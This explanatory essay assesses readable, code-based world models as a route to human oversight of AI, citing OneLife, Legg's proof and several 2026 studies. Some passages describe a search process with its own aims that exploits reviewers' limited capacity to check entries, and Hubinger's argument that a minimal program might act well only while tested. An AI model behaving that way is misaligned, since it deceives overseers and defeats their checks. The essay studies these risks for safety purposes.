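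For oversight, the number of entries that affect a decision may matter more than the total. Suppose a world model with a billion entries recommends a plan and records which ones it used. At a minute each, a team could check 400 entries in a day, but 40 million would be far too many. A symbolic model makes such a record easy to produce, but its length depends on how tightly the parts of the subject are connected. The record also wouldn't show what the model lacks, such as an entry for rain.

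### A short program that grows

Ruthenis wants a readable result and doesn't mind an opaque process. Other researchers have hoped for the reverse, a short and elegant learning algorithm that people understand completely. Wyeth thinks such an algorithm is probably possible but doubts that it would make the AI safe, because it would change itself as it learned until it looked like noise.

One reason is Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. For any program P that guesses the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can write a second program that runs P and outputs the opposite of each guess. P will be wrong about every digit, even though the second program is only a line or two longer than P. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself.

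Legg's result rules out a short program that can learn everything, but not one that can learn most of what people need. Events in the world aren't chosen to defeat a predictor, so a short program could learn a great deal about them.

Wyeth's other main reason is that a fully compressed file looks random. If it contained a visible pattern, someone could use the pattern to make the file shorter. This is why a zip file looks like gibberish in a text editor. Wyeth suggests that packing a mind with deep knowledge may make it look random too, at least from the outside.

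That is a problem for Ruthenis too, since his search also looks for the shortest description. He would reply that the description begins with definitions in Python, which a reader can use to interpret the rest. But a person might still be unable to follow such a program, even though the right computer can run it. Newton's laws are very compact and still readable, but they leave out nearly all the particulars that a complete world model would have to include. Wyeth labels the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", which seems a fair description of the case on both sides.

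A program can also be short and readable while its behaviour is hard to foresee. For example, one program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps, and the number climbs as high as 9,232. Most people would have to run the program to discover this difference, even though they could easily follow its rule.

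Understanding the algorithm could still help. One commenter noted that an elegant and well-understood design might block particular failures, for instance through a built-in limit that stops the AI from giving up everything for a tiny chance of a vast reward. The commenter also warned that understanding a system often means only that "you know how the AI will kill you".

### Could the search have goals of its own?

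If the process that writes a world model can be opaque, people also have to worry that it might have aims of its own. Ruthenis accepts that a powerful enough search might develop them, and lists this among the problems to solve. An opaque search for a stopping formula can at worst return a bad formula, but a search with aims could write a billion entries and exploit the fact that people would check only a few.

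One commenter on the agenda argued that a good world model needs something with goals to build it. One could study wrinkled shirts endlessly, for example, even asking whether a sheep's diet affects the wrinkles in its wool. The commenter thinks only an agent that wants something can decide that this isn't worth knowing. Ruthenis replied that people can decide this when they choose the data, for instance by supplying records about one disease.

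Another objection is that a detailed enough prediction of a clever agent might itself behave like one, and might try to influence whoever was running the model. An accurate model has to predict what people and organisations will do, because much of what happens in the world depends on them. Ruthenis would start by leaving agents out of the data and modelling only biology or physics. The commenter answered that agents are part of biology, and that people's choices affect which observations get recorded.

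A preference for short programs may not keep goals out, because adding a goal can make a program shorter. Suppose we are searching for a program that solves 10,000 mazes, each needing 20 moves. A program that stores every route has to list 200,000 moves, while one that explores outwards from the start until it finds the exit takes perhaps 20 lines. The shorter program pursues a goal, and it will pursue the same goal in mazes outside the original 10,000.

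The program might also have the wrong goal. If every exit in the 10,000 mazes is painted green, "explore until you find something green" works as well as "explore until you find the exit" and needs no more code. A reader would probably notice the word "green" in a 20-line program, but the same mistake could be very hard to find in a huge model whose concepts have no reliable names.

A worse possibility is a program that behaves well only because it is being tested. In his 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that even the smallest solution to some tasks could be deceptive. A deceptive program needs code that an honest one doesn't, to work out what its testers want and decide to go along with them for now. But if the task already requires a model of people, as modeling the world does, most of what it needs is there anyway, so deception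 may add little code.

This means a low score for length isn't evidence that a program has no hidden goals, though short programs may not usually have them.

The method could be dangerous even if the first model it produced was harmless. Another commenter pointed out that an AI company could attach a powerful world model to a system that learns to pursue rewards. Ruthenis agrees and plans to share the details of any strong compression method only with people he trusts.

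### World models that exist today

Researchers already build small world models as programs, usually by having a language model write the code. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, the appeal is that people can inspect, rerun and check a program, whereas a language model's reasoning stays inside the network when it predicts each event directly.

One of the more demanding tests uses Crafter, a survival game with trees, tools and zombies. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) built OneLife, a system that tries to work out the game's rules from a single playthrough. A language model explores the game without being given goals, then writes many small laws in Python. Each law has a condition and an effect. For example, one law describes how zombies move when they see the player.

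When several laws apply to the same thing, OneLife multiplies their predictions after raising each to a fitted power:

p(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^θ₁ × p₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …

The p's are the probabilities that the laws give, and the θ's are the weights. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of stepping left and a 20% chance of stepping right, and no other law applies. With a weight of 1, the model also predicts an 80% chance of stepping left. With a weight of 0.5, it uses the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which are in a ratio of two to one, so it predicts 67%. Someone who read the law without this weight would wrongly expect 80%.

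Khan and colleagues then gave each model a list containing the true next state of the game and several impossible ones, such as a state in which a character had teleported. They counted how often the model ranked the true state first:

| Method | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder, which writes one large program | 0.0% |
| OneLife's laws with an earlier fitting method | 10.8% |
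| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife | 18.7% |

OneLife was the best of these, and it beat the earlier fitting method in 16 of 23 kinds of situation. But it ranked the true state first less than a fifth of the time. It did better at predicting the whole next state, typically getting about 94% of the details right, partly because most details of the game don't change between steps.

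OneLife was still useful for planning. The 2025 version of *One Life to Learn* used it to compare two plans in each of three situations, and its predictions favored the better plan every time. In one situation, a weak player could fight two zombies with or without making a sword first. In the real game, making the sword doubled the damage per second from 1.0 to 2.0. OneLife predicted 1.67 without the sword and 2.03 with it, so it ranked the plans correctly but greatly underestimated the sword's benefit.

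Crafter is an easier test than an economy in one respect. The game is itself a program, so a complete and readable set of rules certainly exists for it, whereas one may not exist for an economy.

A clearly written program can also describe the wrong mechanism. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) reports tests in which language models wrote programs to predict the movement of a robot arm with two links. The data included the angles of both joints and the position of the fingertip. With all three language models, every standard method treated the fingertip as a point that could move freely. If each link is a metre long, such a program could place the fingertip more than two metres from the shoulder, which is farther than the real arm can reach.

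An engineer who read the code might spot this quickly, because the line that moves the fingertip doesn't use the angles. Comparing the programs with one another would not have revealed the mistake, since they shared it.

Other systems rely mainly on automatic checks. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) accepts a program if it has the right form and runs without breaking any of the declared conditions. Sometimes a second AI model also compares the program with the written rules. The programs are readable, but no person has to read them before they are used.

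*Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) checks the program against the world while it runs. Its robot describes its surroundings in code, as named objects with measurements and units, and predicts how the scene should look after each step. If the robot opens a drawer and something pushes it shut, the next observation doesn't match the prediction, and the robot opens the drawer again. Before a prediction can trigger corrections, the team deliberately introduces faults to test whether the prediction detects them. Checking predictions against observations also helps with grounding, because a name like "drawer" has to keep matching what the sensors measure.

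Some of the newest designs are hybrids. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program tracks what is happening in a simulated world and a neural network turns it into video. A person watching the video sees the network's output, which may not match the program's record.

### Has anyone tested the readers?

One reason Khan and colleagues give for writing world models as code is that people should be able to interpret, edit and verify them. But their main experiments measure predictions and plans, not whether people can find a wrong law by reading the code. Published tests of how well people oversee models like these seem to be very rare.

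*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes fairly close to testing whether reading a program helps people predict what it will do. Its researchers wrote ten simple programs for controlling a character, and 25 people tried to predict what characters would do next. The study mainly compared people with an AI system that infers such programs from behaviour. To learn about oversight, researchers could give half of the people the program to read and see whether their predictions improved.

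The researchers could run a harder version with the game Crafter. They would plant faults in a set of laws, such as a law that lets a player mine stone without a pickaxe, and give readers a few days to find them. A second group would look for the same faults in a neural model of the game, which they could test as much as they liked but not read. The researchers would know every right answer because they have the game's code. They could then repeat the experiment with 50, 500 and 5,000 laws to find the number at which reading stops helping.
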